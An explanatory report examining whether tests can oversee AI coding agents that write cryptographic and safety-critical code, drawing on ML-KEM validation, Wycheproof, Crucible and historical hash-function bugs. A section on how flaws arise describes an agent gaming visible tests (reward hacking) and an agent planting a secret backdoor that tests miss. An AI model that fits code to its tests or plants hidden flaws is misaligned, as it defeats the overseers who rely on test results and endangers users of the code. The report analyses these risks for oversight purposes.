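# Can tests oversee AI coding agents that write cryptographic and safety-critical code?

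## What is being checked, and why does the checking fall to tests?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises software over many steps with little human intervention. Someone gives it a task, often with a published document that sets out what the program must do, and the agent returns a working program. Some of these programs would do serious harm if they failed, such as a library that encrypts bank traffic or the controller inside a medical device. Somebody then has to decide whether to trust the program, usually by running it on test inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Whether that is enough depends a good deal on how any errors got into the code.

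### A door lock as the example

A specification is a published document that defines what a program must do. For example, FIPS 203, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over an open network. An implementation is a program written to carry out a specification. A popular specification has many implementations, in different programming languages and for different chips.

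Real cryptographic specifications run to dozens of pages, so take a made-up one. An electronic door lock stores a four-digit code. Its specification is a single sentence: accept an entry if it consists of exactly four digits and matches the stored code, and reject everything else. An implementation might look like this:

```
def check(entry, stored):
    for i in range(len(entry)):
        if entry[i] != stored[i]:
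            return "reject"
    return "accept"
```

The function goes through the entry digit by digit, rejects at the first mismatch, and accepts if it gets to the end without one. For every four-digit entry the answer is right. An empty entry, though, gives the loop nothing to compare, so the function drops straight to its last line and opens the door. (Entering only the correct first digit works too.)

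To notice this, a tester needs an oracle, meaning something that decides whether a program's output on a given input is right. An oracle can be a table of known answers, a second program, a rule such as "never crash", or a person with the specification open. Running a program a million times takes very little effort, but knowing the correct output each time is usually the hard part. The main testing methods differ mostly in where they get that knowledge.

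A test vector includes its own oracle because it pairs a fixed input with the output, or the rejection, that a correct implementation must give. For a lock with stored code 4821, one vector might pair the entry 4821 with "accept" and another 4822 with "reject". The function above passes both, and fails only when someone adds a vector such as one pairing 482 with "reject".

A conformance suite is a set of tests meant to show whether an implementation follows a specification. For the lock, the tests might cover right codes, wrong codes and entries with letters. If nobody thought to test entries of the wrong length, the flawed function passes the whole suite.

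Differential testing doesn't require known answers. The tester runs the same inputs through two or more implementations and examines every difference in their outputs. A second, correct lock program would reject the empty entry that the first one accepts, and a person could then check the specification to see which is wrong. If both programs had the same flaw, they would give the same outputs and the tester would miss it.

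In fuzzing, a tool automatically generates large numbers of inputs. A fuzzer that produced only four-digit codes could try all 10,000 entries against all 10,000 stored codes, 100 million pairs, and the flawed function would answer correctly every time. If the fuzzer also varied the length, it would find the flaw almost at once, provided that some oracle flagged "accept" as the wrong answer.

In their plain form, these methods all check only outputs, so they can miss a side channel, which is information that leaks through how a program runs, such as the time it takes. The lock function stops at the first wrong digit, so a guess with the right first digit takes slightly longer to fail. Someone who can measure that difference can find the code one digit at a time, in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000, even though every answer the function gives is correct.

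Formal verification replaces examples with a machine-checked proof that the code has a stated property on every input the proof covers. No valid proof that the lock meets its one-sentence specification can exist until someone fixes the flaw, but a proof about only four-digit entries succeeds with the flaw still in place. Neither proof would cover timing.

### Right for every user, wrong for one attacker

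Most software receives its inputs more or less by chance. If a word processor mangles one strange file in a million, it annoys the few people who have such a file, and the maker fixes the bug after they complain. Testing works well for such software because tests that resemble ordinary use tend to reveal the bugs that ordinary users would have met.

Attackers can choose the inputs they send to security code, so a bad input is dangerous however rarely it turns up in normal use. An attacker who has found it can send it every time. Tenants who always type four digits could use the flawed lock for years without a problem, and a test suite modelled on their behaviour would miss the flaw too.

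Users also seldom report flaws in security code. A message encrypted with an easily guessed key still decrypts correctly for the recipient, so neither side has a reason to report a fault. Much of the code's job is to reject forged signatures, malformed keys and altered messages. Honest users seldom send any of these, so they are unlikely to notice if the code accepts them.

The lock example also makes testing look easier than it is. A tester can try every four-digit code in seconds, but a 32-byte key has 2^256 possible values, a number with 78 digits. Tests of real cryptography can therefore only sample the possible inputs, and an attacker can search the inputs they missed.

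The risk to safety-critical code, such as the software in a braking system, is often an unusual combination of circumstances that never came up in a test drive, rather than an attacker.

### Three ways for the code to be wrong

The empty-entry flaw could have got into the lock in more than one way, and how it got there matters more than the flaw itself to someone deciding how far to trust a passing test.

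A flaw in the code could be an honest mistake, where the agent misread the specification or forgot a case, as human programmers do. The agent wasn't trying to get past the tests, so more tests and more varied ones have a fair chance of catching the mistake. That chance is lower than it looks if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, because an agent that forgot about short entries in the code may well forget about them in the tests too.

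Or the agent could have fitted the code to the tests. Agents typically write some code, run the tests, and revise the code repeatedly in response to the failures. Suppose the suite contains one short entry, 482, and the agent's first version wrongly accepts it. The agent could follow the specification and require exactly four digits, or it could add a line that rejects entries of length three. Both changes make the test pass, but the second still allows entries of two digits, one digit or none. Researchers call the second change reward hacking because it scores well on the measure, here the tests, without doing what was wanted. The natural remedy is a held-out test, which the agent cannot see while it writes the code. A held-out entry of 48 would expose the second change.

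A planted flaw is a deliberate defect in the code. For instance, the lock might open for a second code that only the flaw's author knows. That author could be the agent, or a person who tampered with the agent or its instructions. Held-out tests help much less against planted flaws than against code that an agent has fitted to the visible tests. Fitted code tends to break on new tests because it never did the job in general, whereas a lock with a second secret code works correctly on every input except the one its author picked.

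The code does not show which of these happened, because the loop in the lock function would look the same whether its author was careless or malicious. A reviewer who finds the flaw can fix it without knowing, but a reviewer who finds nothing and has only a clean test run has to assume something about the author before concluding anything from that run. With human programmers, the assumption of good faith was usually correct, and it was based on things like reputation and employment contracts. It is less clear what should justify that assumption for an agent.

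### How much agents write, and how much people read

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in the filings for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took the figure from the October filing, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) took it from the amended version of 2 November. According to the amended filing, the average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was also more than 45 times the 2024 average.

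*When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, puts the share for May above 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025, and reports that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The eightfold and 45-fold increases may not be directly comparable, since a few very heavy users can raise an average without changing what is typical. Lines of code also measure quantity over quality, and according to the essay the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The quantity still matters for oversight, because reviewers have to read the code. An engineer who spent half an hour a day on colleagues' changes in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read the same proportion at 45 times the volume.

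Anthropic is an extreme case. By mid-2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, accounted for 4.5% of commits (saved changes) across public projects on GitHub, the largest host of shared code. That is about 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. None of these figures separates cryptographic code from the rest.

A lot of new cryptographic code is about to be written. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses methods such as ML-KEM that are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found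 weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies now aim to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so even a perfect implementation of the affected methods has them, and checking code against its specification would not have found them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but those standards need to be implemented quickly, and agents will probably write many of the implementations.

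On GitHub, a programmer or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, which other people can inspect before someone merges it into the project. According to the blog Votazz (2026), a study accepted at EASE, a software engineering conference, found that 61% of agents' pull requests got no review before somebody merged or closed them. About 10% of the reviewed ones, or roughly 4% of the total, had only human reviewers. The 61% includes proposals that projects closed without using, so the share of merged changes that got no review may be different. Amplifying, a site that tracks agents' work on GitHub, counted only merged changes in the more significant projects and found that 54.5% of them had no human reviewer in July and August 2026. That sample had 268 pull requests, so sampling error alone is about six points either way. Both figures probably overstate how much goes completely unread,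 because a developer may read an agent's change in an editor without leaving a trace on GitHub.

When people do take part, they often steer the agent ("fix this failure") more than they inspect its code, according to research surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). However, the survey also cites a finding that human reviewers put AI-generated code through more rounds of review than human-written code. More rounds don't necessarily catch the dangerous flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers of agents' security patches in open-source projects often missed recurring weaknesses in the patches they merged, while rejecting other changes over minor issues.

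*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper without new data, goes much further. It argues that human review of agents' code gives no genuine assurance, because reviewers approve code that looks correct and passes its tests, and because real scrutiny takes too much effort. This seems too strong, since the evidence shows that reviewers miss a good deal, but there is little evidence about what they catch. Still, if a reviewer approves code partly because the tests passed, the review is no longer independent of the tests, and a flaw that the tests missed has a good chance of getting past the reviewer too.

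Even careful reviewers can have too much code to read. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes how the bottleneck in shipping software at Google's Office of the CTO moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people cannot read as fast as Claude writes, and it already uses an automated Claude reviewer to check every proposed change. When the company tried that reviewer on its past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but leaves about two thirds for other checks to catch.

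Tests are the obvious candidate because they run in seconds, give consistent results, and can be run by the agent while it works. People already define success for agents this way. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, gives a model a real codebase and bug report, and asks for a change that fixes the issue and passes the project's own tests. In a similar Anthropic exercise, Claude must make a small AI training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Nobody has to read the rewritten program to produce these scores. SpecBench, a benchmark for coding agents, notes that as people read less of the code, oversight is reduced to the test suite.

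## What do test vectors and conformance suites check?

The most common test in a cryptographic suite is the known-answer test, a test vector with a valid input. ML-KEM has three operations to test. The first computer runs key generation, which produces a public key and a private key, and sends the public key to a second computer. The second computer runs encapsulation on the public key, which produces a shared secret and a ciphertext, and sends back the ciphertext. The first computer then runs decapsulation on the ciphertext with its private key and gets the same shared secret.

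Key generation and encapsulation both use fresh random bytes, so a correct program gives a different output every time, with no fixed answer to check against. Testers therefore choose the random bytes themselves. FIPS 203, NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism*, defines an internal version of each operation that takes the random bytes as an ordinary input, and permits access to these versions only for testing. Every correct implementation must produce identical keys and ciphertexts when given the same bytes.

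Known-answer tests catch many ordinary mistakes. Cryptographic operations mix their inputs so thoroughly that a wrong constant or a skipped step usually changes the whole output, which a handful of test vectors will expose. According to a NIST page archived in 2012, 27% of the algorithms that makers voluntarily brought in for testing had security flaws, which the makers corrected during the tests.

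### NIST's validation tests

US federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography must use products that have passed NIST's validation. Celi, who manages the part of validation that tests algorithms, describes it in *CAVP / CMVP Perspective on KEMs* (2025). A NIST server sends inputs to the implementation and compares the outputs with the right answers, so nobody has to look at the code. ML-KEM had 225 test cases, 25 for each of the three operations at each of three security levels. Accredited laboratories do the official runs, but anyone can ask for access to a free demonstration server.

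A small adapter program, called a harness, passes the server's inputs to the implementation and collects the outputs. If the harness rejects a deliberately malformed key before the implementation receives it, the server records a correct rejection even though the implementation might have accepted the key.

The method dates from 1977, when NIST's predecessor introduced tests for DES, the encryption standard of the time. Gait's *Validating the Correctness of Hardware Implementations of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* describes 291 fixed cases, which exercised every basic element of the algorithm, and a long "Monte Carlo" run on pseudorandom data. The Monte Carlo run was partly meant to catch devices designed only to pass the fixed cases, so people worried about products being fitted to their tests long before coding agents existed.

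NIST is open about what its validation leaves out. Celi (2026), in *ACVP ML-KEM JSON Specification*, says the tests do not cover public keys of the wrong length, the strength of the random number generator, or whether the program erases its intermediate secrets. Hash function tests also used to leave out very long messages, so Mouha and Celi introduced a Large Data Test in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*. FIPS 203 warns that an implementation can meet all of the standard's requirements and still be insecure.

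### Where the right answers come from

The expected answer in each vector usually comes from running a reference implementation, a program that the designers publish alongside the specification. Any bug in that program then ends up in the vectors. Suppose the maker of the door lock had generated its vectors by running the flawed function. The expected answer for an empty entry would be "accept", and a correct lock, which rejects an empty entry, would fail the test.

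Something like this happened with ML-KEM, though the discrepancy was harmless. It came up in the discussion that followed *ML-KEM negative, intermediate, and edge case test vectors* (2023), a post by Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who works on the Go programming language. Sophie Schmieg of Google had shared her own vectors. Another implementer, Francisco Vial-Prado, followed the draft standard and could match them only after swapping two blocks of random bytes. Schmieg's generator drew the blocks in the opposite order from the draft. The reference implementation did the same, so Schmieg's code had passed the official vectors.

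The specification can also be wrong. C2SP, a community project that maintains cryptographic specifications and test vectors, reports in *ML-KEM Intermediate values* that the 2023 draft of FIPS 203 accidentally reversed two index numbers. NIST's official example values kept the original order, so a program that followed the draft exactly would not have matched them. A failed vector therefore shows a mismatch, but not whether the program, the specification or the vector is wrong. NIST's examples also used the same value for every random input, so a program that mixed up two of those inputs would still have matched.

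Publishers of test vectors usually guard against wrong answers by comparing several implementations before publication. *PQC*, from the testing laboratory atsec, reports that while NIST was developing its reference code, it checked intermediate results against implementations available to atsec.

### Inputs that a program must reject

Some test vectors contain invalid input that the code should reject. In ML-KEM, for example, these vectors can test the check on a public key, which is mostly a list of numbers called coefficients. Arithmetic on the coefficients wraps around at 3329 (the modulus), so a valid coefficient is between 0 and 3328. But each coefficient is stored in 12 bits, which can hold any number up to 4095. The code should therefore reject a key that contains any of the 767 values from 3329 to 4095.

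FIPS 203 requires a "modulus check" to catch keys that contain numbers of 3329 or more. The program decodes the key, which reduces each number to its remainder after division by 3329, then encodes the result and compares it with the original key. If the two differ, the key is invalid.

| Number in the key | After decoding | After encoding again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3328 | 3328 | 3328 | accept |
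| 3329 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 4095 | 766 | 766 | reject |

Ordinary known-answer tests can't detect an implementation that leaves this check out. Each test starts from a random seed, runs key generation, and passes the resulting public key to encapsulation. Correct key generation always reduces the coefficients before it encodes them, so the key never contains a coefficient above 3328. On such keys, a program without the check gives the same outputs as a program with it, no matter how many of these tests a tester runs.

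Someone has to build the bad keys deliberately. Valsorda published a set that covers every value from 3329 to 4095 in every position in the key, so it also catches a program that checks only some positions. Schmieg also made vectors with out-of-range values, and others with keys and ciphertexts of the wrong length. Random bytes in place of a key would also work, since a key contains hundreds of 12-bit values and about 19% of possible values are out of range. The tester would still need to know that the program should reject the key.

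It is less clear how much this check matters. Earlier versions of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, did not have it. In *Public-key validation in ML-KEM draft standard*, Schwabe (2023) summarised a debate about whether to keep it. The main argument for the check was that a program shouldn't compute on input it knows to be malformed. The arguments against it were that programmers often ignore error codes and that it catches only one of many ways to generate a bad key. For example, a key made entirely of zeros passes. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, another cryptographer in the discussion, saw no obvious security reason for the check. Engineers at the chip maker NXP wanted to keep it because malformed inputs have so often broken cryptographic code, and NIST did keep it.

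NIST's validation tests took longer to include the key check. Celi's description from February 2025 has no test of it, and NIST had already issued 52 validations for encapsulation and decapsulation by then. A ticket from OpenJDK, the open-source Java project, shows that NIST had added a test by October 2025. Celi describes the current test as modifying a key to contain a value "greater than Q", where Q is the modulus, 3329. If that wording is exact, a program with an off-by-one error that accepts 3329 but rejects larger values would still pass.

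### Vectors built from past attacks

Project Wycheproof, started by Google engineers, collects test vectors aimed at mistakes that people have made before. Bleichenbacher and Duong (2016) explained in *Project Wycheproof* that the team surveyed the research literature and turned most of the known attacks into tests. At launch the project had more than 80 test cases, which had already uncovered over 40 security bugs. Bugs in some widely used libraries let the team recover private keys.

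Wycheproof's developers warned, "Passing the tests does not imply that the library is secure". It means only that the library resists the attacks that the tests try to detect. Volunteers now maintain the collection. C2SP's *Wycheproof* lists ML-KEM and NIST's post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, among the algorithms it covers.

An intern at the security firm Trail of Bits ran the Wycheproof test vectors in July 2024 against elliptic, a JavaScript library with over 10 million downloads a week. The firm's *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof*, published in November 2025, reports five vulnerabilities, two of them fairly serious.

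One was a missing range check. An EdDSA signature contains a number *s*, which must be smaller than a fixed number *n*, but elliptic never checked this. The verification arithmetic wraps around at *n*, so *s* and *s* + *n* behave identically. Anyone with a valid signature could therefore make a second one for the same message without the private key. They could not sign a new message this way, but systems that must accept the same signatures could accept different ones. The mistake closely resembles the missing modulus check in ML-KEM, and ordinary tests miss it for the same reason, since an honest signer never produces an *s* that is too large.

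The other serious flaw made elliptic reject some valid signatures. Verification begins by hashing the message, and if the hash is longer than *n*, the program should drop the extra bits from the end. For a 256-bit hash and a 192-bit *n*, it should drop the last 64 bits. But elliptic measured the hash's length after converting it to a number, which discards any zeros at the front. One Wycheproof vector has a hash that begins with four zero bytes. The library measured it as 224 bits long, dropped 32 bits instead of 64, and rejected a valid signature.

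Trail of Bits puts the probability of this failure at 2^-32, or about one in four billion, the chance that a hash begins with four zero bytes. The code in the post suggests the failure is far more common, because a single leading zero byte, which occurs in one hash in 256, already makes the library drop 56 bits instead of 64. If so, checking a thousand random signatures from a correct library would very probably have exposed the flaw on the affected curves, without a specially built vector.

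The maintainers fixed the range check on the day Trail of Bits reported it. They never replied about the rejected signatures, and that flaw was still there 16 months later. Wycheproof had been public for more than seven years when the intern ran it. C2SP now encourages projects to run the vectors automatically on every code change to catch such flaws before release.

Test writers find some edge cases by knowing how programmers tend to write code. Decapsulation checks a ciphertext by encrypting the recovered message again and comparing the two ciphertexts. If they differ, it returns a random-looking substitute secret and gives no error. A programmer working in C might compare them with `strcmp`, which is meant for text and stops at the first zero byte. If both ciphertexts begin with a zero byte, `strcmp` treats them as equal, and the program accepts a ciphertext it should reject. This happens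 by chance for about one in 65,536 bad ciphertexts. The reference implementation's vectors don't cover this case, so C2SP supplies some that do.

Other cases are so rare that testers have to search for them. Encapsulation expands a short seed in the public key into a long list of numbers below 3329. It reads a stream of hash output in 12-bit pieces and discards any piece that is too large, until it has 256 numbers. This takes about 470 bytes on average. Valsorda found seeds that need more than 575 bytes, which happens by chance about once in 275 billion tries, and Schmieg found some that need 591. These seeds expose code that cannot read enough hash output.

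The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein objected that these vectors could give false confidence. A programmer might reserve a fixed amount of memory for the hash output and enlarge it only until the available tests pass. An attacker willing to search longer than the testers did could find a public key that makes the program read past the end of that memory, possibly into secret data. Schmieg thought this unlikely because programmers would naturally write a loop with no fixed limit, and a fixed limit would be an obvious flaw. He may be right about experienced cryptographic programmers, but a coding agent that revises its code until the tests pass is closer to the programmer Bernstein described.

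Bernstein suggested a test that replaces the hash function with a fake one whose output forces the maximum number of discards. Schmieg replied that this could add a security risk, because code built to accept a fake hash function might also accept one from an attacker.

### Thousands of results in one hash

Random tests can be written without knowing where the bugs are, but storing their expected outputs takes a lot of space. The reference implementation's 10,000 ML-KEM test cases fill tens of megabytes even when compressed. Valsorda's *Accumulated Test Vectors* describes a way to replace them with a single short value.

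The method relies on SHAKE128, a hash function that can produce an endless stream of bytes that looks random but is the same on every computer. The test program takes a seed from the stream, generates a key pair, and adds the public key to a running hash. It runs encapsulation with more bytes from the stream and adds the ciphertext and the shared secret. It checks that decapsulation recovers the same secret, then decapsulates an invalid ciphertext and adds the substitute secret that decapsulation returns. After 10,000 rounds, it compares 16 bytes of the running hash with the expected value. If they match, every output that went into the hash was, for practical purposes, correct.

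The Go project runs 100 rounds in its quickest checks and 10,000 by default, which takes a couple of seconds. Developers can also run a million, which would need more than a gigabyte if the vectors were stored. The same method can test every possible input when there are few enough, as Go does for the low-level ML-DSA functions that take a single number from 0 to 8,380,416.

The drawback is that a failed test doesn't show where the error is. One wrong bit in one output changes the whole final hash, whether the error was in the first round's key or the last round's ciphertext. Valsorda accepts this because a developer who has just changed some code usually knows where to look. For someone writing an implementation from scratch, he recommends vectors that list the intermediate values of each step. A coding agent would have the same difficulty finding its mistake, but it would also have no individual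 failing input to write a special case for.

Accumulated vectors still need a trustworthy source of answers. When the Go developers compared one of their results with another implementation's, the first implementation they tried also had a bug. The random ML-KEM rounds also use only valid public keys, so even a million of them would not detect a missing modulus check. Valsorda notes that keys that should be rejected need separate vectors.

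### Fifteen implementations in one suite

In March 2026 the consultancy Symbolic Software released *Crucible*, a conformance suite that combines several of these methods. It has 26 distinct checks for ML-KEM and 17 for ML-DSA, which target mistakes that the company's auditors had found in real code. Each check runs at three security levels, which gives 78 tests for ML-KEM and 51 for ML-DSA. The company ran the suite on 15 implementations, including those that Amazon, Cloudflare and the Go language use. It ran the ML-KEM tests on 14 of them and the ML-DSA tests on four, for 1,296 test executions in total.

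The company reported two conformance gaps and no security vulnerabilities. These are the ML-KEM results:

| Implementation | Passed | Failed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible's own reference | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| libcrux; Kyber-K2SO | 54 each | 0 | 24 each |
| AWS-LC; CIRCL; liboqs; wolfCrypt | 33 each | 0 | 45 each |
| Go standard library | 25 | 0 | 45 |
| mlkem-native; itzmeanjan | 21 each | 0 | 45 each |
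| Bouncy Castle | 25 | 2 | 45 |
| pq-crystals reference; PQClean | 19 each | 2 each | 45 each |
| pqcrypto | 21 | 6 | 45 |

The first gap was the modulus check. PQClean, pqcrypto and the reference code from Kyber's designers (pq-crystals) all accepted a public key containing the number 3329. pqcrypto is a wrapper around PQClean, so their failures are not independent, and the designers' code is older than the requirement. Crucible's software labels the failure "critical", but the company's write-up calls it a conformance gap because in practice two programs might derive different secrets from the same bad key.

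The second gap was in Bouncy Castle, a popular Java library, which accepted a private key of 2,399 bytes where the standard requires 2,400. The missing byte belongs to the hidden value used to generate the substitute secret. An attacker wouldn't normally control someone else's private key, so the gap is more likely to harm a user whose key file is damaged and who gets no error message.

The finding of "no vulnerabilities" is based on fewer tests than the 1,296 reported executions, because that total includes skipped tests. Of the 1,092 ML-KEM executions, 543 were skips, 469 were passes and 12 were failures. The remaining 68 were errors, which the company left out of its results and attributed to harnesses that support only one security level. Eleven of the 14 implementations skipped 45 of the 78 tests because they don't expose internal steps, such as their fast multiplication routine, to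 outside programs.

Symbolic Software argued for building Crucible on the grounds that NIST's tests check only final outputs and miss bugs in the steps between. But for most of the implementations, Crucible also had to rely on tests of the final output. The company argues in the suite's documentation that these tests catch the same internal bugs through their effects, and they probably do catch many of them. Crucible's two "timing" checks look at whether repeated signatures match or vary, and the documentation mentions no measurement of how long signing takes.

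Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits, with more than 300 engagements since 2017, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other checks miss things. It also wrote two of the tested implementations, Kyber-K2SO and the reference. Another implementation, libcrux, passed every test it could run, although Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises that formally verified library. Mostly clean results for competitors' and critics' code do not obviously help sell audits, which makes them somewhat more believable.

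## Which bugs in human-written cryptography got past the tests?

People have been writing cryptographic code for decades, so there is a long record of flaws that survived testing. The best-measured part of that record comes from a competition that NIST ran from 2007 to 2012 to choose a new hash function, SHA-3. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, which serves as the message's fingerprint. In a digital signature, the signer signs the hash rather than the message, so if an attacker can find a second message with the same hash, the signature is valid for that one too.

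NIST received 64 entries and accepted 51 into the first round. Each entry had to include a reference implementation in C and test vectors that the team produced with NIST's generator. The teams were specialists implementing their own designs, and their code was public. Reviewers reported bugs in several entries in 2008 and 2009, but nobody reported any more during the rest of the competition.

### Tests that compare a program with itself

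Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018) later ran a new set of tests on the submissions and found bugs in 41 of the 86 reference implementations. Mouha (2025), in *The Road from Academic Research to OpenSSL Contributions*, counts by algorithm instead and reports bugs in 24 of the 51 first-round candidates, 5 of the 14 that reached the second round, and 2 of the 5 finalists. The share with bugs went from 47% to 40% as NIST narrowed the field, although five finalists are too few to say much about a trend.

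Each of the new tests checked whether the program's outputs were consistent with a property that every hash function must have, so none of them needed a known answer.

The Bit-Contribution Test changes part of the message and checks that the hash changes too. If it doesn't, the program is ignoring some of its input. The Bit-Exclusion Test changes bits that are stored alongside the message but aren't part of it, and checks that the hash stays the same. For example, a five-bit message is stored in an eight-bit byte, which leaves three extra bits. The Update Test feeds the program a message in pieces and checks that the hash is the same as when the message is fed in whole.

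A tester can run all of these tests on a new algorithm that has no published test vectors. However, they can miss a program that is consistently wrong. If a programmer mistyped one of the algorithm's constants, the hashes would all be incorrect, but they would still change when the message changed and stay the same when it didn't. A single known-answer test would catch that mistake. Each kind of test catches bugs that the other misses, but the competition had used only one kind systematically.

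Testing every combination of message length and split would take too long. Mouha and colleagues used combinatorial methods to choose a set of inputs that was several orders of magnitude smaller and detected the same faults.

### The piece that BLAKE forgot

Most hash libraries accept a message in two ways. A program can pass the whole message to a function usually called Hash, or it can call Init once, Update for each piece of the message, and Final to get the result. The second way is convenient for a large file, or for a message that a program assembles from several parts.

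The algorithm works on blocks of a fixed size. If a piece ends partway through a block, the library keeps the leftover bytes in a small area of memory, called a buffer, until the next piece arrives. The most serious bugs in this record were in this bookkeeping, which involves no cryptography.

BLAKE was one of the five finalists in the SHA-3 competition. Its 256-bit version uses blocks of 64 bytes. Suppose a program calls Update with 48 bytes and then again with 64. The first 48 bytes go into the buffer. Correct code would then take 16 bytes from the second piece to complete the block, process it, and keep the remaining 48 for later. BLAKE's code processed the second piece as its own block and discarded the first 48 bytes.

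The resulting hash did not depend on those 48 bytes. If they contained the name of the person receiving a payment, an attacker could replace the name without changing the hash, so the signature on the payment would still be valid.

The bug was in every BLAKE implementation submitted to the competition, starting in 2008. It became known in September 2015, when a note on the BLAKE website mentioned a fix for incorrect hashes "in specific use cases". A known-answer test that passes the message in one call can't trigger the bug, because the buffer is empty. Comparing the submitted implementations with each other wouldn't have revealed it either, since they all had it. The Update Test found it automatically.

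### Messages longer than the tests

The CoreCrypto library provides basic cryptography on iPhones, iPads and Macs. Mouha and Celi found that 11 of its 12 hash functions never finished when given a message of about 4 GiB or more.

The threshold exists because a 32-bit number can only go up to 4,294,967,295, one less than the number of bytes in 4 GiB. CoreCrypto's code calculated how many bytes of the message made up complete blocks, and a badly chosen constant then erased all but the lowest 32 bits of the result.

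To illustrate with small decimal numbers, suppose the code keeps only the last two digits of a number and a block is 10 bytes. For a 100-byte message, the number of bytes processed should be 100, but the code keeps 00. After processing the blocks, it subtracts 0 from the number of bytes remaining, which leaves 100, so it starts again and loops forever.

The code would have been correct on an older 32-bit processor. At least one programmer at Apple seems to have known that the hashing code supported only 32-bit lengths, because another function had a comment about this limit beside it and refused longer inputs. Most functions that used the hashing code had no such check. One of them verified Ed25519 signatures, so an attacker could freeze a program by sending it a very long message, even with an invalid signature.

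Apple's CoreCrypto had been through NIST's validation many times and was part of 20 validated products. NIST's hash tests used messages of at most 65,535 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. According to the guidance for those tests, short messages like these were adequate for finding errors. The SHA-3 competition included one message of 1 GiB, but that would also have been too short to trigger the CoreCrypto bug.

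NIST responded with the Large Data Test. Sending several gigabytes to every tester would be impractical, so the server sends a short pattern and a total length, and the tester's harness repeats the pattern to fill that length. The implementation hashes the result, and the server compares the hash with its own. According to Mouha, the test later found bugs in the SHA-3 code of GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, and in NSS, the cryptographic library from Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

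The *ACVP Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) still lets a product's maker choose whether to take the test, and which of four sizes to use (1, 2, 4 or 8 GiB). A product tested only at 1 and 2 GiB would pass even with Apple's bug.

### A sum that wraps around

In October 2022, Mouha disclosed a bug in the SHA-3 code written by the designers of Keccak, the algorithm that won the SHA-3 competition. Their code was correct in the first two rounds, but they introduced the bug for the final round in January 2011 by changing one variable from 64 bits to 32. The faulty code was public for almost 12 years, and Python and PHP both included it.

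The mistake was in the check that stops a new piece of the message from overflowing the current block. The code added the number of bytes already waiting to the number of new bytes. If the sum was larger than a block, the code took only as many new bytes as would fit.

Suppose again that a number can hold only two decimal digits, so that after 99 it wraps around to 0. A block is 10 bytes, and 3 bytes are already waiting, which leaves room for 7.

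| New bytes | True sum | Sum after wrapping | Larger than 10? | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 8 | no | 5 |
| 20 | 23 | 23 | yes | 7 |
| 97 | 100 | 0 | no | 97 |

In the last row, the sum wraps to 0, so the check passes and the code writes 97 bytes into a space for 7. The other 90 overwrite whatever is stored next in memory. In the real code, a short piece followed by one of nearly 4 GiB triggered the bug. Because the attacker chose the message, they also controlled what was written into that memory, and could use this to forge hashes or run a program on the victim's computer. The US vulnerability database rated the bug's severity 9.8 out of 10.

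The fix mostly rearranges the comparison. The corrected code checks whether the number of new bytes exceeds the room left, so here it compares 97 with 10 − 3 = 7. That subtraction can't wrap because the buffer never holds more than a block. The code also has to make the comparison before it shortens the length to 32 bits, or a very long piece could still look short.

Two existing tests had each met one of the two conditions for triggering the bug. The 2018 study fed messages to Keccak in pieces and found no bugs, presumably because none of the pieces was close to 4 GiB. The Large Data Test used long enough messages but passed each in a single call, with nothing waiting in the buffer. To trigger the bug, a tester would have had to split a message and make one of the pieces huge. Ordinary software can do this unintentionally. For example, Ed448 signature verification feeds 124 bytes of other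 data into the hash before the message.

After the discovery, Mouha and Celi proposed adding a test to NIST's validation in which the server specifies a series of pieces for the implementation to hash in order. More than three years later, *ACVP SHA3 and SHAKE JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) lists four types of test, none of which feeds a message in pieces. One of them, the Large Data Test, requires a single Update call. An implementation with the 2011 bug could therefore pass all four.

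Mistakes in this part of SHA-3 code keep appearing. *Fix Sha3 Update and add more unittest* repaired the Update function in Dawn, a Google graphics project, and added tests. Until then, all the vectors in the test file had come from NIST's published examples.

Mouha (2023) found the Keccak bug with KLEE, a tool that treats an input such as the message length as an unknown and works through the paths a program could take, instead of running it on chosen values. KLEE took less than a second to find an input that sent the Keccak code into an endless loop, and the same investigation uncovered the buffer overflow. The method also exposed a previously unknown bug in Grøstl, another finalist, that had been there since 2008. Its effect depended on the compiler used to turn the source code into a runnable program. With one common compiler the program would almost certainly crash, and with another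 it gave two different messages the same hash.

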